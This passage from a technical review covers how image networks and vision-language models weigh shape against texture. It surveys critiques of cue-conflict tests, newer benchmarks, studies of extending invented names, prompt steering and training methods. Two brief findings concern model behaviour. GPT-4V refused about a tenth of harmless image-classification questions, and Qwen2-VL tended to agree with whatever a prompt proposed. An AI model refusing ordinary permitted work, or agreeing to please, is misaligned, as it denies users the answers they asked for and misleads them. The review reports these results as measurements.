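Kim and colleagues also object to the formula for the score. Suppose one network names the shape in 80 percent of the images and the texture in 20 percent, while another names the shape in 8 percent and the texture in 2 percent. Their scores are

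80 / (80 + 20) = 0.8 and 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8

The second network names neither cue in 90 percent of the images, but the formula excludes those images. If the network had previously named the texture in 12 percent of the images and the shape as often as it does now, its score would have doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 only because it got worse at texture.

The original test also considers only 16 categories. If a network's first choice is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, and its second is "cat", the test records "cat". Kim and colleagues report that when they allowed all categories, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4 percent of cue-conflict images and the texture in 21 percent. With the restricted list, the figures were 20 and 30 percent. But the effect on an individual network's score can be much smaller. ResNet-50 scored 19 percent with all categories and 22 percent with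 the restricted list.

### Measuring each cue separately

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the two cues in separate pictures. It has ten categories that people recognize mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten they recognize mainly by texture, such as strawberries. The shape pictures are white contours on black. For the texture pictures, the researchers cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them so that no outline remained. A separate group of 66 people recognized 99 percent of the shapes and 87 percent of the textures.

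For each picture, the network ranks all its categories from most to least likely. Its sensitivity to shape is the average of 1/*r* over the shape pictures, where *r* is the rank of the correct category. Ranks of 1, 2 and 100 would give (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.50. Sensitivity to texture is calculated the same way. The network's preference for shape is its sensitivity to shape divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

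The table compares the old score with the new sensitivities for four versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently. Stylized pictures are made by style transfer. Adversarial training uses pictures with small changes designed to mislead the network.

| Training | Old score (percent) | Sensitivity to shape | Sensitivity to texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Blended and partly erased photographs | 20 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
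| Ordinary and stylized pictures | 37 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Strong adversarial training | 74 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The network with strong adversarial training was by far the most like people on the old score, but it was the worst of the four at recognizing shapes. The network trained on blended and partly erased photographs was the best at recognizing both shapes and textures, but it had the lowest old score. The standard network was almost equally sensitive to shape and texture, although the old test classified it as strongly texture-biased.

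REFINED-BIAS calculates preference from a learner's sensitivity to each cue, not from its choices when the cues conflict. If we use human accuracy in place of sensitivity, people's preference for shape would be 0.99/(0.99 + 0.87), or about 53 percent, although they choose shape almost every time in cue-conflict images. A learner can be equally good at recognizing two cues and still consistently follow one of them when they disagree. The new preference score therefore measures something different from the old one, and the sensitivities are more informative than their ratio.

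White contours are also unlike the photographs that most of these networks learned from, so a low sensitivity to shape may partly reflect trouble with line drawings. The choice of categories can also change the result. Kim and colleagues judged their benchmark partly by whether it detected a stronger preference for shape after four kinds of training that should increase that preference. It did for all four, but with less distinctive categories, none of the four effects was statistically reliable.

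### The same pieces in a different arrangement

A network can give the correct shape answer for a cue-conflict image without relying on the whole shape. Kim and colleagues found that the categories networks recognized best by shape in these images tended to be the ones they recognized best from edges, not from silhouettes. For example, a network could use the outline of an ear regardless of where the ear is.

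Doshi and colleagues therefore tested whether networks recognize objects from the arrangement of their parts. They used a picture-generating model to make 72 pairs of "visual anagrams", in which both pictures consist of the same 16 square pieces. The pieces might form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. The network chooses from nine kinds of animal for each picture, and a pair counts as correct only if the network names both animals correctly. Guessing at random would get about 1.2 percent of the pairs right (1/9 × 1/9). A network that looked only at the pieces, and not at their arrangement, could not tell the two pictures apart.

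ResNet-50 got 16.7 percent of the pairs right. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels got 23.6 percent, and SigLIP, a vision transformer trained to match pictures with text, got 77.8 percent. The two transformers were almost equally accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs, at 76.4 and 75.0 percent, so accuracy on photographs is a poor predictor of this ability. The best of the 86 networks came close to human performance.

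A network might be able to solve the anagrams from the seams where neighboring pieces meet. Doshi and colleagues tested this with BagNets, networks that can only combine information within small areas. The BagNets got between 1 and 6 percent right, so the seams are probably not enough. The researchers also altered DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. Its performance on the anagrams dropped sharply when each patch in a middle layer could draw only on nearby patches. Performance hardly changed when each patch could draw only on distant ones, so DINOv2 was evidently relating distant parts of the picture.

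Across all 86 networks, the anagram and shape-bias scores had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41 percent of the variation in the other. Stylized and adversarial training raised the shape-bias score substantially but had little effect on the anagram score. Removing the background texture from cue-conflict images, without changing the networks, raised the shape-bias score about as much as stylized training did.

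The anagram test has only 72 pairs, so each pair changes the score by 1.4 percentage points. The pictures also look like paintings, which may favor networks trained on varied web pictures over those trained only on ImageNet. But unfamiliarity with paintings probably does not explain the whole difference in scores. All the pictures were in the same style, yet in ResNet-50's final layer, two different animals made of the same pieces were more alike than two wolves made of different pieces. In a high-scoring network trained with text, the two wolves were more alike.

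### Finding the intact picture

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, used an odd-one-out test that requires no naming. Each trial showed a photograph and two artificial pictures with the same local patterns in a scrambled arrangement. A network's answer was the picture whose internal representation was furthest, on average, from the other two. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

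People chose the photograph in 85.5 percent of trials, and a standard ResNet-50 did so in 69.4 percent. A ResNet-50 trained only on stylized pictures, which had the highest score of all the networks on cue-conflict images, did so in 52.6 percent. When Wen and colleagues added stylized pictures to ordinary training, the figure was 73.3 percent, slightly better than the standard network. Training on stylized pictures therefore need not harm a network's use of overall structure, but it does not improve it much. *The Shape of Events* (2026) likewise found that a network trained on stylized pictures lost accuracy about as fast as a standard network when the researchers shuffled or rotated pieces of the image.

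How a network was trained made a larger difference than its design. In Wen and colleagues' test, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels scored 54.8 percent. Another with the same design, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, scored 93.7 percent, which was higher than people's score. This does not show that it perceives shape better than people do, because the same procedure produced both artificial pictures, and a network could group them by any trace it left. A learner can also find the odd one out by detecting a difference in arrangement, without recognizing the object.

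This may be why the tests of overall shape do not always rank models the same way. The transformer trained on labels did better than ResNet-50 on the anagrams but worse on the odd-one-out test. "Global shape perception" may therefore be several abilities, and a single test cannot measure them all.

*BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on silhouettes of objects, also with mixed results. For 16 open models, average accuracy on everyday ImageNet categories fell from 41.4 percent with ordinary pictures to 6.2 percent with silhouettes, but on a collection of thin objects it fell only from 47.5 to 46.5 percent. A silhouette lacks the lines inside an object as well as its texture, and the researchers also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels on the longer side. They report no human results for these two collections, so it is unclear how much of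 the drop comes from the models and how much from the missing information.

*GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 vision-language models and seven people to identify things such as an animal made of text symbols or a word hidden in a landscape. The models averaged 18.7 percent and the best reached 29.7 percent, while the people averaged 66.4 percent. On ordinary photographs of animals, the models averaged 78.4 percent. The gap between models and people in finding hidden wholes is large, but some of the tasks involve Chinese idioms or the identities of people in abstract portraits, so the total score is not a measure of object shape.

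### What remains of the texture finding

Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that when texture covers the whole picture and conflicts with shape, networks with standard ImageNet training usually follow texture, while people usually follow shape. This finding has held up. Studies by Wen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues both found a score of about 22 percent for ResNet-50, the same as in the original study. The critics accept the answers used to compute the score but dispute what the score means.

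A shape-bias score does not show that networks recognize ordinary photographs mainly by texture, because studies that remove shape or texture cues disagree about which matters more. Nor does a higher score show that a network is better at perceiving whole objects. Both interpretations are common. Standard networks do process shape differently from people, but "texture bias" describes only part of the difference. ResNet-50 depended more than people on details that shuffling or smoothing removes, and it was worse at finding the intact picture.

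A sound benchmark would start by showing that people can recognize both cues in its pictures. For cue-conflict images, it would report shape answers, texture answers and all other answers as shares of all images, so that a network could not improve its result by recognizing less. It would test each cue on its own, then remove cues in several steps and by more than one method, measuring the damage at each step. A separate test would rearrange the same parts into different objects. People and networks would see the same pictures. Researchers would test several training runs of each network, since Ritter and colleagues found that networks with the same design and data can differ in their preferences. To compare networks with children learning words, the benchmark would also need unfamiliar objects with new names.

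## How vision-language models extend a new word

A vision-language model can take nearly the same test as a child. Most of these models combine a vision encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, with a language model, which uses these and the words of the prompt to write an answer. The answer can therefore depend on what the encoder extracts from the picture, what the language model has learned about names, and how the researcher words the question.

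### Shape against color, in pictures and in words

Allen and colleagues (2025), in *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities*, tested whether these models prefer shape to color. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini a few examples of a new category that didn't settle whether shape or color defined it. Suppose a red circle is a dax and a blue square is not. A blue circle is then a dax if shape defines the category, but not if color does.

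The researchers used three procedures and presented the examples as either pictures or written descriptions. The models generally showed a moderate preference for shape over color, which was usually stronger when the examples were pictures. The size of both effects depended on the model and the procedure, and the results were noisy when the examples of a category varied.

The shape preference in vision-language models tends to be stronger for pictures than for text descriptions such as "a blue circle". This suggests that the visual side of the model adds to the preference. If it came only from what the language model had learned from text about how people use nouns, it should be about as strong for both.

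The order of adjectives in written examples also affected how the models generalized. A model might extend a category differently after reading "round blue" than after reading "blue round". Allen and colleagues offer a pragmatic explanation, that a speaker's wording is a clue to what the speaker thinks is important. A picture has no word order, so it doesn't give this clue.

This is plausible, but a model could produce the same effect more simply, by giving more weight to a word in a certain position. English speakers usually put shape before color, so a listener who reasons about the speaker should take more notice of "blue round", which breaks the convention, than of "round blue". A model that responds only to position should treat the two orders alike. Testing the models in a language with a different usual order would help distinguish these explanations.

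Children also use wording as a clue. They go by shape less often when "dax" is an adjective than when it is a noun. *Word learning and the acquisition of syntactic–semantic overhypotheses* (2018) describes a computer model that reproduces this pattern. The model learns grammar and word meanings together, and uses the regularities it finds to infer a new word's meaning from its place in the sentence. So a learner can respond sensibly to wording by using patterns in the language, without reasoning about what a speaker intends.

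Children also treat solid objects and substances differently, which would make a harder test for a model than shape against color. The closest work on models is *Individuation in Neural Models with and without Visual Grounding* (2024), which studies how visual experience affects the distinction between objects and substances. But it examines a model's internal representations and does not test how the model extends a new noun. *DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares vision-language models directly with children on vocabulary, grammar and similarity, but it does not test extending a new noun from one example either.

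### Ninety objects with invented names

The most detailed comparison with people comes from Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?* They used an image generator to make pictures of 90 things and gave each an invented name. Thirty were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich". Another thirty were combinations, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster, or a lion covered in bird feathers. The last thirty resembled nothing in the real world.

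The researchers then changed each picture in eleven ways, in up to 20 steps, each applied to the result of the last. Some changes altered the object's structure by deforming its shape or adding or removing parts. Others gave the picture a new texture, color, background or artistic style, or degraded it, for example with visual noise. The full set has 19,176 pictures.

The study tested five models: Qwen2-VL 7B, Idefics3 8B, Molmo2 8B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one procedure, the model received a picture of the original object, captioned with its invented name, among four other captioned pictures. It then had to fill in the name for a picture of a changed version. The models used the invented names most often for the wholly new objects and least often for the familiar ones. GPT-4o mini was especially likely to call a familiar object by its usual name.

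Tür and colleagues compare this to mutual exclusivity, children's tendency to assume that an object has only one name. However, the models had to complete a sentence about what *best* describes the picture, and "chair" is a good answer for a chair. The result shows that a familiar name competes with a new one, but a model that answers "chair" may still have learned what "blomwich" refers to.

For the three models with open weights, the researchers also measured how likely the model considered the invented name. Each name consisted of three tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, so the score was

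score = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + log *p*₃) / 3

where each *p* is the probability of a token given everything before it. The score fell as the changes grew stronger in all three models, even though some of them went on producing the name about as often as before. A model can thus register that an object has changed without changing what it calls it.

A third procedure compared the model with people. The model received a picture of the original object with its name, then a picture of a changed version, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether the name could apply to both. Thirty adults answered the same question. Each rated 80 of 800 pairs of pictures, so every pair received three ratings.

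Both people's and models' ratings fell fastest when parts were missing or added, and next fastest when shapes were deformed or artistic styles were cruder. Changing the color or background had little effect on most models' ratings. This pattern is a form of shape bias, and it appeared with objects the models could not have seen in training.

Tür and colleagues measured the agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of two sets of ratings. It is 1 when the orders are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when reversed. The table gives the correlation between each model's average ratings and people's. The first column covers seven kinds of change at eight strengths each, and each of the others covers one kind at all eight strengths.

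| Model | All changes | Parts removed | Shape deformed | Color changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3 8B | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.79 | −0.52 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.59 | −0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.97 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because they combine very different kinds of change. A model can score well by rating recolored objects above dismembered ones and weaker changes above stronger ones. Agreement is less consistent within a single kind of change. With only eight points, a correlation must exceed about 0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance, and for deformed shapes only Idefics3's does. The negative correlations for color probably mean little, because the ratings stay close to 7 and so can hardly be ranked.

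### Where people stop and models continue

Despite this agreement about order, the models applied the names much more widely than people did. By the tenth step of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating had fallen below 3 ("somewhat disagree"), while most models were still between 4 ("neutral") and 6 ("agree"). At least when parts were removed, the models eventually rejected the names too, with ratings between 1 and 2 for the strongest changes.

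By the final step, people also rated changed versions of the wholly new objects about two points lower than changed versions of familiar ones, while the models rated both about the same. Tür and colleagues relate the difference in people's ratings to *essentialism*, the idea that people think of a category as having a hidden nature that survives changes in appearance. On this view, a dog that has lost its tail is still a dog because its hidden nature hasn't changed.

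A simpler explanation is that people have seen many chairs and know how much chairs can vary, but have seen only one example of a new object. A cautious learner would extend the new object's name less widely, whether or not it believed in hidden natures. Either way, the models did not draw the distinction that people drew.

Some of the disagreement may reflect the model's tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes. To test this, Tür and colleagues gave Qwen2-VL 1,000 pairs of pictures of entirely different objects and asked whether the invented name could apply to both. Its most common rating was 3, but it answered 6 in 30 percent of cases, mostly when the second picture showed a wholly new object. The human participants saw five unrelated pairs as attention checks, and all of them disagreed or strongly disagreed every time.

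The result of this control makes Qwen2-VL's other ratings hard to interpret, just as children's answers are hard to interpret when they tend to say yes. The model's high ratings for deformed objects might come from a broad interpretation of the name, a tendency to agree, or both. The researchers did not run the control on the other four models, so it is unclear how much of their overextension comes from a tendency to agree.

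A model's rating of a name is not always a good guide to how it will use the name. GPT-4o mini's ratings followed people's ratings most closely, but their correlation with how often the model produced the name was only 0.29. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was 0.86.

The researchers inspected 100 pairs of pictures from neighboring steps and found 18 flawed, either because the intended change was missing or because something else had changed too. The strongest changes can also leave little of the object to name. The last step of the artistic style change is meant to be an almost blank page, and the removal of parts can end with the torso. A low rating for such a picture may mean that the object is gone, not that its shape is wrong. But these flaws affect people and models alike, so they do not easily explain why people stopped sooner.

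The study also tested only adults. Young children stretch familiar words further than adults do, for example by calling a cat "doggie", so models that overextend by adult standards might look more childlike if researchers tested children on the same pictures. All five models are well behind the strongest ones available in December 2026. Newer models may be better at limiting how far a word extends, but a higher correlation alone would not show this.

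### Why a correct ranking does not give a correct boundary

Suppose people rate five changed versions of a dax, with average ratings of 6.5, 5.5, 4.5, 2.5 and 2, and a model rates the same versions 6.9, 6.6, 6.0, 5.2 and 4.6. The order is identical, so Spearman's correlation is 1. But if any object rated above 4 counts as a dax, people accept three of the objects and the model accepts all five. Any change to the model's ratings that preserves their order will leave the correlation at 1, however far it moves the boundary between objects the model accepts and objects it rejects.

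In this example, a cut-off of 5.5 instead of 4 would make the model agree with people about all five objects. But a single cut-off probably wouldn't correct overextension in general, because people seem to shift theirs with the kind of object, as they did for familiar and new things, and with the examples they have seen.

Vera (2026), in *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning*, reanalyzed experiments that Lewis and Frank published in 2018, in which 520 adults learned new words from one or three example pictures. For each word, the adults then chose everything else it could name from 24 more pictures. Vera measured how far each of these pictures was from the examples by comparing its representation in a vision network with the average representation of the examples.

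Visual distance partly explained how people extended the word. Among pictures from the same broad domain as the examples, such as animals, people extended the word less often to pictures that were visually more distant from the examples. This held when distance was measured with any of the eight trained networks that Vera used. It also held with a network that had random weights, so the effect does not depend entirely on what a network has learned.

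But the choice of examples had a large effect that distance did not explain. After seeing three closely matched examples, such as three Dalmatians, adults extended the word to only 1.1 percent of the most different members of the domain. After seeing three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5 percent, even though the average distance between these pictures and the examples differed only modestly.

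Bayesian accounts of word learning offer an explanation. If a word covers *N* things and a speaker picks *n* examples of it at random, the probability of any particular set of examples is

P(examples) = 1 / *N*ⁿ

If a new word could mean either "Dalmatian", covering 10 animals, or "animal", covering 200, a particular Dalmatian is 20 times as probable an example under the first meaning (1/10 against 1/200). Three Dalmatians are 20³, or 8,000, times as probable, because they would be a strange coincidence if the word meant "animal". A Dalmatian, a cow and a frog rule out the narrow meaning. The examples can therefore greatly change which objects the learner thinks the word covers, even if every test object looks as similar to the examples as before.

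This account predicts that people extend a word less widely after seeing three Dalmatians than after seeing one, but Lewis and Frank found that this effect depended on the order of the trials. The effect of matched versus varied examples is much larger.

Vera also built artificial learners on the vision networks and gave them the same examples and test pictures. People's acceptance rose by 76.4 percentage points between matched and varied examples. No learner with a single cut-off reproduced that increase, and the best learner's acceptance rose by 66.7 points. The shortfall is only about one of the 12 test pictures, and Vera describes the comparison as exploratory, so it is weak evidence against a fixed cut-off. More importantly, two learners that accepted the same share of pictures from the domain chose different ones, so a model can match people in how widely it extends a word and still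 apply the word to the wrong things.

These learners used only visual distance, whereas a vision-language model could in principle take into account how varied its examples are. To test whether it does, researchers would need to vary both the examples and the test objects, and compare the model with people on each object.

### How far a prompt can move a model

A model's default preference would matter less if the model could follow an instruction to go by texture instead of shape. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* They used the cue-conflict images from 2018, so their results concern familiar categories and not new words. The models answered a neutral question about which of 16 listed categories best described the image.

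Most of the vision-language models had shape-bias scores between 53 and 74 percent. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4V, which scored 48 percent and refused to answer about a tenth of the questions. CLIP, whose vision encoder many of the models used, scores about 60 percent. The models therefore favored shape in most cases, far more often than ResNet-50 (22 percent) but much less often than people (96 percent).

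The researchers then asked some of the models to identify the "primary shape" or the "primary texture" in the image. Asking for shape often made little difference to the score, while asking for texture lowered it more. They also had a language model search for better prompts, telling it how each attempt changed the score. InternVL-Chat 1.1 scored 68 percent with the neutral question, and the prompts they tried lowered that to as little as 49 percent but raised it to only 72 percent at most.

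Accuracy hardly changed, so the shifts did not come merely from the models getting worse at recognizing one of the two cues. But the prompt search used the same images as the final measurement, so the best prompts might work less well on new images.

People's range is also limited. Their shape-bias score fell only to about 70 percent when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape. But those people could seldom identify the texture, so the images may explain some of the limit in both people and models.

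Some of the models' preference for shape or texture seems to come from how the language model uses the encoder's output. The three models that Gavrikov and colleagues examined put nearly all the probability on one answer, and the second most likely answer was usually not the competing category. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the top two answers were the shape and the texture in only 17.7 percent of images. Yet the encoders' choices differed from those of the full models often enough to suggest that information about both cues had reached the language model.

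Those models are now more than two years old. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of newer open models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families. The tests used seven kinds of conflict, but none set shape against texture. Some images, for example, showed two objects side by side, one object partly covering another, or the name of one object written across a picture of another. Others combined the coarse outlines of one picture with the fine detail of a second, or showed three objects in red, green and blue.

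The table shows how often people and Qwen3.5-9B chose the object that matched each cue, as a percentage of answers that matched any of the cues. People heard only the neutral question. The last column shows the model's results after the researchers trained 32 extra inputs to its vision encoder for each cue, without changing the model's weights. Guessing would give 50 percent, or 33 percent for the colors.

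| Cue | People | Model, neutral prompt | Model, targeted prompt | Model, trained inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left half | 51.2 | 53.3 | 100.0 | 98.5 |
| Written word | 32.5 | 12.0 | 98.5 | 97.7 |
| Object in front | 59.5 | 52.9 | 68.4 | 99.3 |
| Object behind | 40.5 | 47.1 | 63.2 | 97.3 |
| Coarse outlines | 79.5 | 55.8 | 63.1 | 99.3 |
| Fine detail | 20.5 | 44.2 | 58.2 | 87.4 |
| Green | 71.2 | 47.1 | 48.8 | 86.2 |
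| Blue | 8.8 | 20.3 | 29.0 | 29.7 |

A prompt could direct the model to the left half or the written word almost perfectly, but worked much less well for the other cues. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models responded better to targeted prompts. The earlier study had found no sign of this, but its evidence came mainly from one pair of models.

To find out why some prompts failed, Gavrikov and Uselis's team trained simple classifiers to identify each cue from the models' internal responses. The classifiers identified objects by their position with at least 96 percent accuracy at the best layer. They reached at most 72 percent for coarse and fine detail, and at most 49 percent for the three colors. So prompts worked best for cues that were easy to identify from the model's response to the picture. The trained inputs could do more because they changed that response, whereas a prompt can only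 select from the information already in it.

The study did not test shape against texture, so it does not show how far a prompt could shift these newer models from one to the other. The older results suggest that texture would be harder to select than the left half of a picture, but easier than the color blue.

Examples in the prompt worked much less well than instructions, although children usually learn what a new word depends on from examples. The researchers showed four models five solved examples in which the answer always followed the same cue. The examples usually had little effect, or pushed the model in the same direction whatever they showed. Gemma-4-E4B, for instance, chose the lower of two objects about 95 percent of the time, whether the examples favored the lower object or the upper one.

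The models often failed to notice the pattern, but this only partly explains why they often didn't apply it to new questions. When the researchers asked them to explain examples in which the written word was always right, the models described the rule correctly in at least 74 percent of their explanations. But when they answered new questions after such examples, none of the four chose the written word more than 40 percent of the time. They had to reply immediately with a single letter, so a model that can reason before it answers might do better.

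## Training networks to favor shape as people do

Researchers have found many ways to raise the shape-bias score of image-recognition networks, and a few models now score as high as people. But the score comes from a single kind of test, and a network that matches people on it can still differ from them in which pictures it gets wrong.

### Redrawing the training pictures

The 2018 study that made the texture preference widely known also showed how to reverse it. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to redraw every photograph in ImageNet in the style of a painting chosen at random from about 79,000. Two pictures of cats could then have brushstrokes from different paintings, so the surface no longer indicated the category, though the outlines mostly survived. After training only on these stylized pictures, ResNet-50 scored 81 percent on the cue-conflict images, up from 22 percent.

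The stylized pictures made texture less useful. The network limited to small patches had included the correct category in its top five predictions for 70 percent of ordinary photographs, but it managed only 10 percent when the researchers trained and tested it on stylized pictures. An ordinary ResNet-50 managed 79 percent. What it learned from stylized pictures also carried over to ordinary photographs, where it reached 83 percent. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16 percent on stylized pictures.

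Training on stylized pictures instead of ordinary photographs reduced the share of ordinary photographs for which ResNet-50's first answer was correct from 76.1 to 60.2 percent. Geirhos and colleagues raised it to 76.7 percent by training a network on both kinds of picture and then again on ordinary photographs. But texture is a useful clue in ordinary photographs, so training on both kinds encourages reliance on shape less than training on stylized pictures alone.

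A network may not need to learn much to change its preference. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) took a network that had learned 20 ImageNet categories from ordinary photographs and froze nearly all its weights. They then used stylized pictures to adjust only the numbers that rescale and shift its internal signals. This raised the number of cue-conflict images for which the network gave the shape answer from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network must already have contained much of the necessary information about shape, which fits what Hermann and colleagues found.

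### Imitating the development of infant vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little contrast or color. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) asked whether starting with poor vision would make networks rely more on shape. They collected measurements of how people's vision improves from birth to age 25, and altered the training pictures to match a simulated age that rose during training. In one version, each pass through the training pictures stood for two months of life.

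The researchers altered the pictures in three ways. They blurred them to imitate poor visual acuity and faded them toward gray to imitate weak color vision. To imitate low contrast sensitivity, they split each picture into patterns of light and dark, from coarse to fine, and deleted every pattern too weak to pass a threshold. The threshold fell as the simulated age increased, so the network gradually received more of each picture.

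Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on 1.5 million pictures in 565 everyday categories. With standard training it scored 34 percent for shape, and three versions of the infant "diet" raised this to 70, 83 and 90 percent. The mildest version also raised accuracy on ordinary pictures, from 63.0 to 65.0 percent, while the middle one lowered it by 4.3 percentage points. The shape score can therefore rise a lot without lowering accuracy, but getting close to the human score did lower it. The researchers chose these versions partly by their scores on the same cue-conflict images, which could make the results look slightly better than they are. However, the middle version also raised the score substantially in eight other network designs.

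Contrast sensitivity mattered most. In a separate comparison, a network whose training imitated only its development scored 73 percent, compared with 41 percent for acuity alone and 85 percent for all three together. Lu and colleagues explain that the strong coarse patterns in a picture carry the layout of an object, whereas the weak ones carry mostly texture. The order of training also mattered, because when they shuffled the simulated ages, the network favored shape less despite receiving the same range of alterations.

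These networks showed a strong preference for shape by a simulated age of about 20 months, which Lu and colleagues compare to the shape bias of two-year-olds. The resemblance is loose because the children were extending new names, while the networks were sorting pictures into categories they had practiced since the start of training. Lu and colleagues also caution that their pictures do not faithfully reproduce what infants see. The method may be a good way to train a network even if children come to favor shape for other reasons.

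*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that learn without labels from videos of objects. The training imitates how infants' color vision and acuity develop, and adds the smooth changes of view that infants experience over short periods. Each part made the networks more robust to damaged pictures.

### More data, larger models and language

Some models favor shape more even though nobody designed their training to make them do so. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports a shape bias of 87 percent for ViT-22B, a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. The model's training data was also enormous and varied, so the score does not show whether the model's size or its data made the difference.

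More training data is not always enough to make a network favor shape. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested a ResNet-50 that had learned without labels from 100 million additional pictures. Its shape bias was 21 percent, the same as that of a ResNet-50 with standard training.

Models that learn from pictures and captions usually score higher than networks trained on ImageNet. The ViT-H-14 model of OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, scores 60 percent. But these models also learn from far more pictures, so their scores don't isolate the effect of the captions. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* describes a better-controlled comparison of networks trained on the same labeled pictures with and without help from a language model.

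The study tested two kinds of help. In explicit guidance, a language model turns a written description of each category into a list of numbers. The vision network then learns to minimize

total loss = classification loss + λ ‖Sᵥ − Sₗ‖² / N²

Here N is the number of pictures in a batch, Sᵥ is a table of similarities between the network's representations of these pictures, and Sₗ is the same table for the descriptions of their categories. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. If the descriptions of cats and dogs are more alike than those of cats and trucks, the network is pushed to represent pictures of cats and dogs as more alike than pictures of cats and trucks. In implicit guidance, the researchers place a frozen piece of a language model between the vision network and its final classifier instead of adding a term to the loss.

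Both kinds of guidance moved the networks' answers on cue-conflict images from texture toward shape. Explicit guidance also raised accuracy on a smaller version of ImageNet from 58.7 to 65.6 percent. The reason for the shift toward shape is less clear, since a description of a cat can mention fur as easily as ears. The study suggests that language encourages more abstract features. Guidance also helped when the misleading clue was the background. In the training pictures for one test, water birds usually appeared in front of water. Accuracy for water birds in front of land was 12.5 percent without guidance, 18.2 percent with explicit guidance and 20.2 percent with implicit guidance. Language may therefore weaken a network's reliance on several convenient clues, including texture.

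Another approach fits a network's representations to people's judgments of which things are alike. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues have developed methods of this kind. A network could in principle learn from these judgments when texture matters and when shape does. But the result would depend on how researchers worded the question, as it does with children.

### Learning what pictures look like

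Most classifiers are *discriminative*: they learn only how probable each category is for a given picture. A *generative* classifier learns how probable the picture is for each category, and chooses the category that fits the picture best. Imagen, Google's text-to-image model, scores 99 percent for shape when researchers use it as a classifier. This is slightly above the human score and led some researchers to suspect that human vision is generative too.

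Wolff and colleagues found a simpler explanation. Imagen first shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes fine detail, whereas OpenCLIP receives 224 by 224. When they shrank OpenCLIP's pictures to 64 by 64 and enlarged them back, its score rose from 60 to 91 percent. Blurring the pictures raised it to 96 percent, the same as people's. A ResNet-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, reached 80 percent on blurred pictures. None of these networks had extra training, and their scores rose because the texture was harder to detect in the test pictures.

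This shows that a network can get a high score without generative training, but not that generative training has no effect. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, isolated the effect by training networks that had the same design and data but different mixtures of the two objectives. Such a network gives a picture *x* a number *f*(*x*, *y*) for each category *y*, and the same numbers serve both purposes:

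P(*y* given *x*) = exp *f*(*x*, *y*) / Σ exp *f*(*x*, *y*′)

P(*x*) is proportional to Σ exp *f*(*x*, *y*′)

where the sums run over all categories *y*′. Suppose there are two categories, and the network gives them the numbers 2 and 1 for one picture and 5 and 4 for another. It assigns the first category a probability of 73 percent in both cases, because only the difference between the numbers matters. But it treats the second picture as about 20 times as probable as the first. Discriminative training ignores this overall level, while generative training adjusts it so that realistic pictures come out as more probable than unrealistic ones.

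The shape-bias score rose with the generative share of the training, reaching almost 70 percent. Chang Ortega and colleagues argue that a patch of texture is often enough to name a category, but that a picture is only realistic if its parts fit together. To test this, they changed the cue-conflict images in small steps that raised the probability each network assigned to them. This increased shape answers in networks with a substantial generative share but had almost no effect in the purely discriminative one.

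They also compared the networks with people on six benchmarks, including judgments of gloss and of how similar two distorted pictures look. They conclude that a mixture of the two objectives always comes closest to people. For the cue-conflict images, this seems to hold only when the measure includes accuracy as well as shape, since the shape score kept rising with the generative share. The best mixture varied by benchmark. A generative share of 0.3 best matched which parts of a picture people find informative, while 0.8 best matched how people's answers differ on ambiguous pictures.

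### Whether networks make the same mistakes as people

Two observers can be equally accurate and still find different pictures difficult. In 2021, Geirhos and other researchers released a benchmark that measures this, called model-vs-human. It contains 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The benchmark calculates *error consistency*, which is

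κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two observers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 72 percent of the time, they would agree on about 60 percent of the pictures by chance (0.72² + 0.28²). If they agree on 77 percent, κ is about 0.43, which is the average for pairs of people. The table gives Wolff and colleagues' results.

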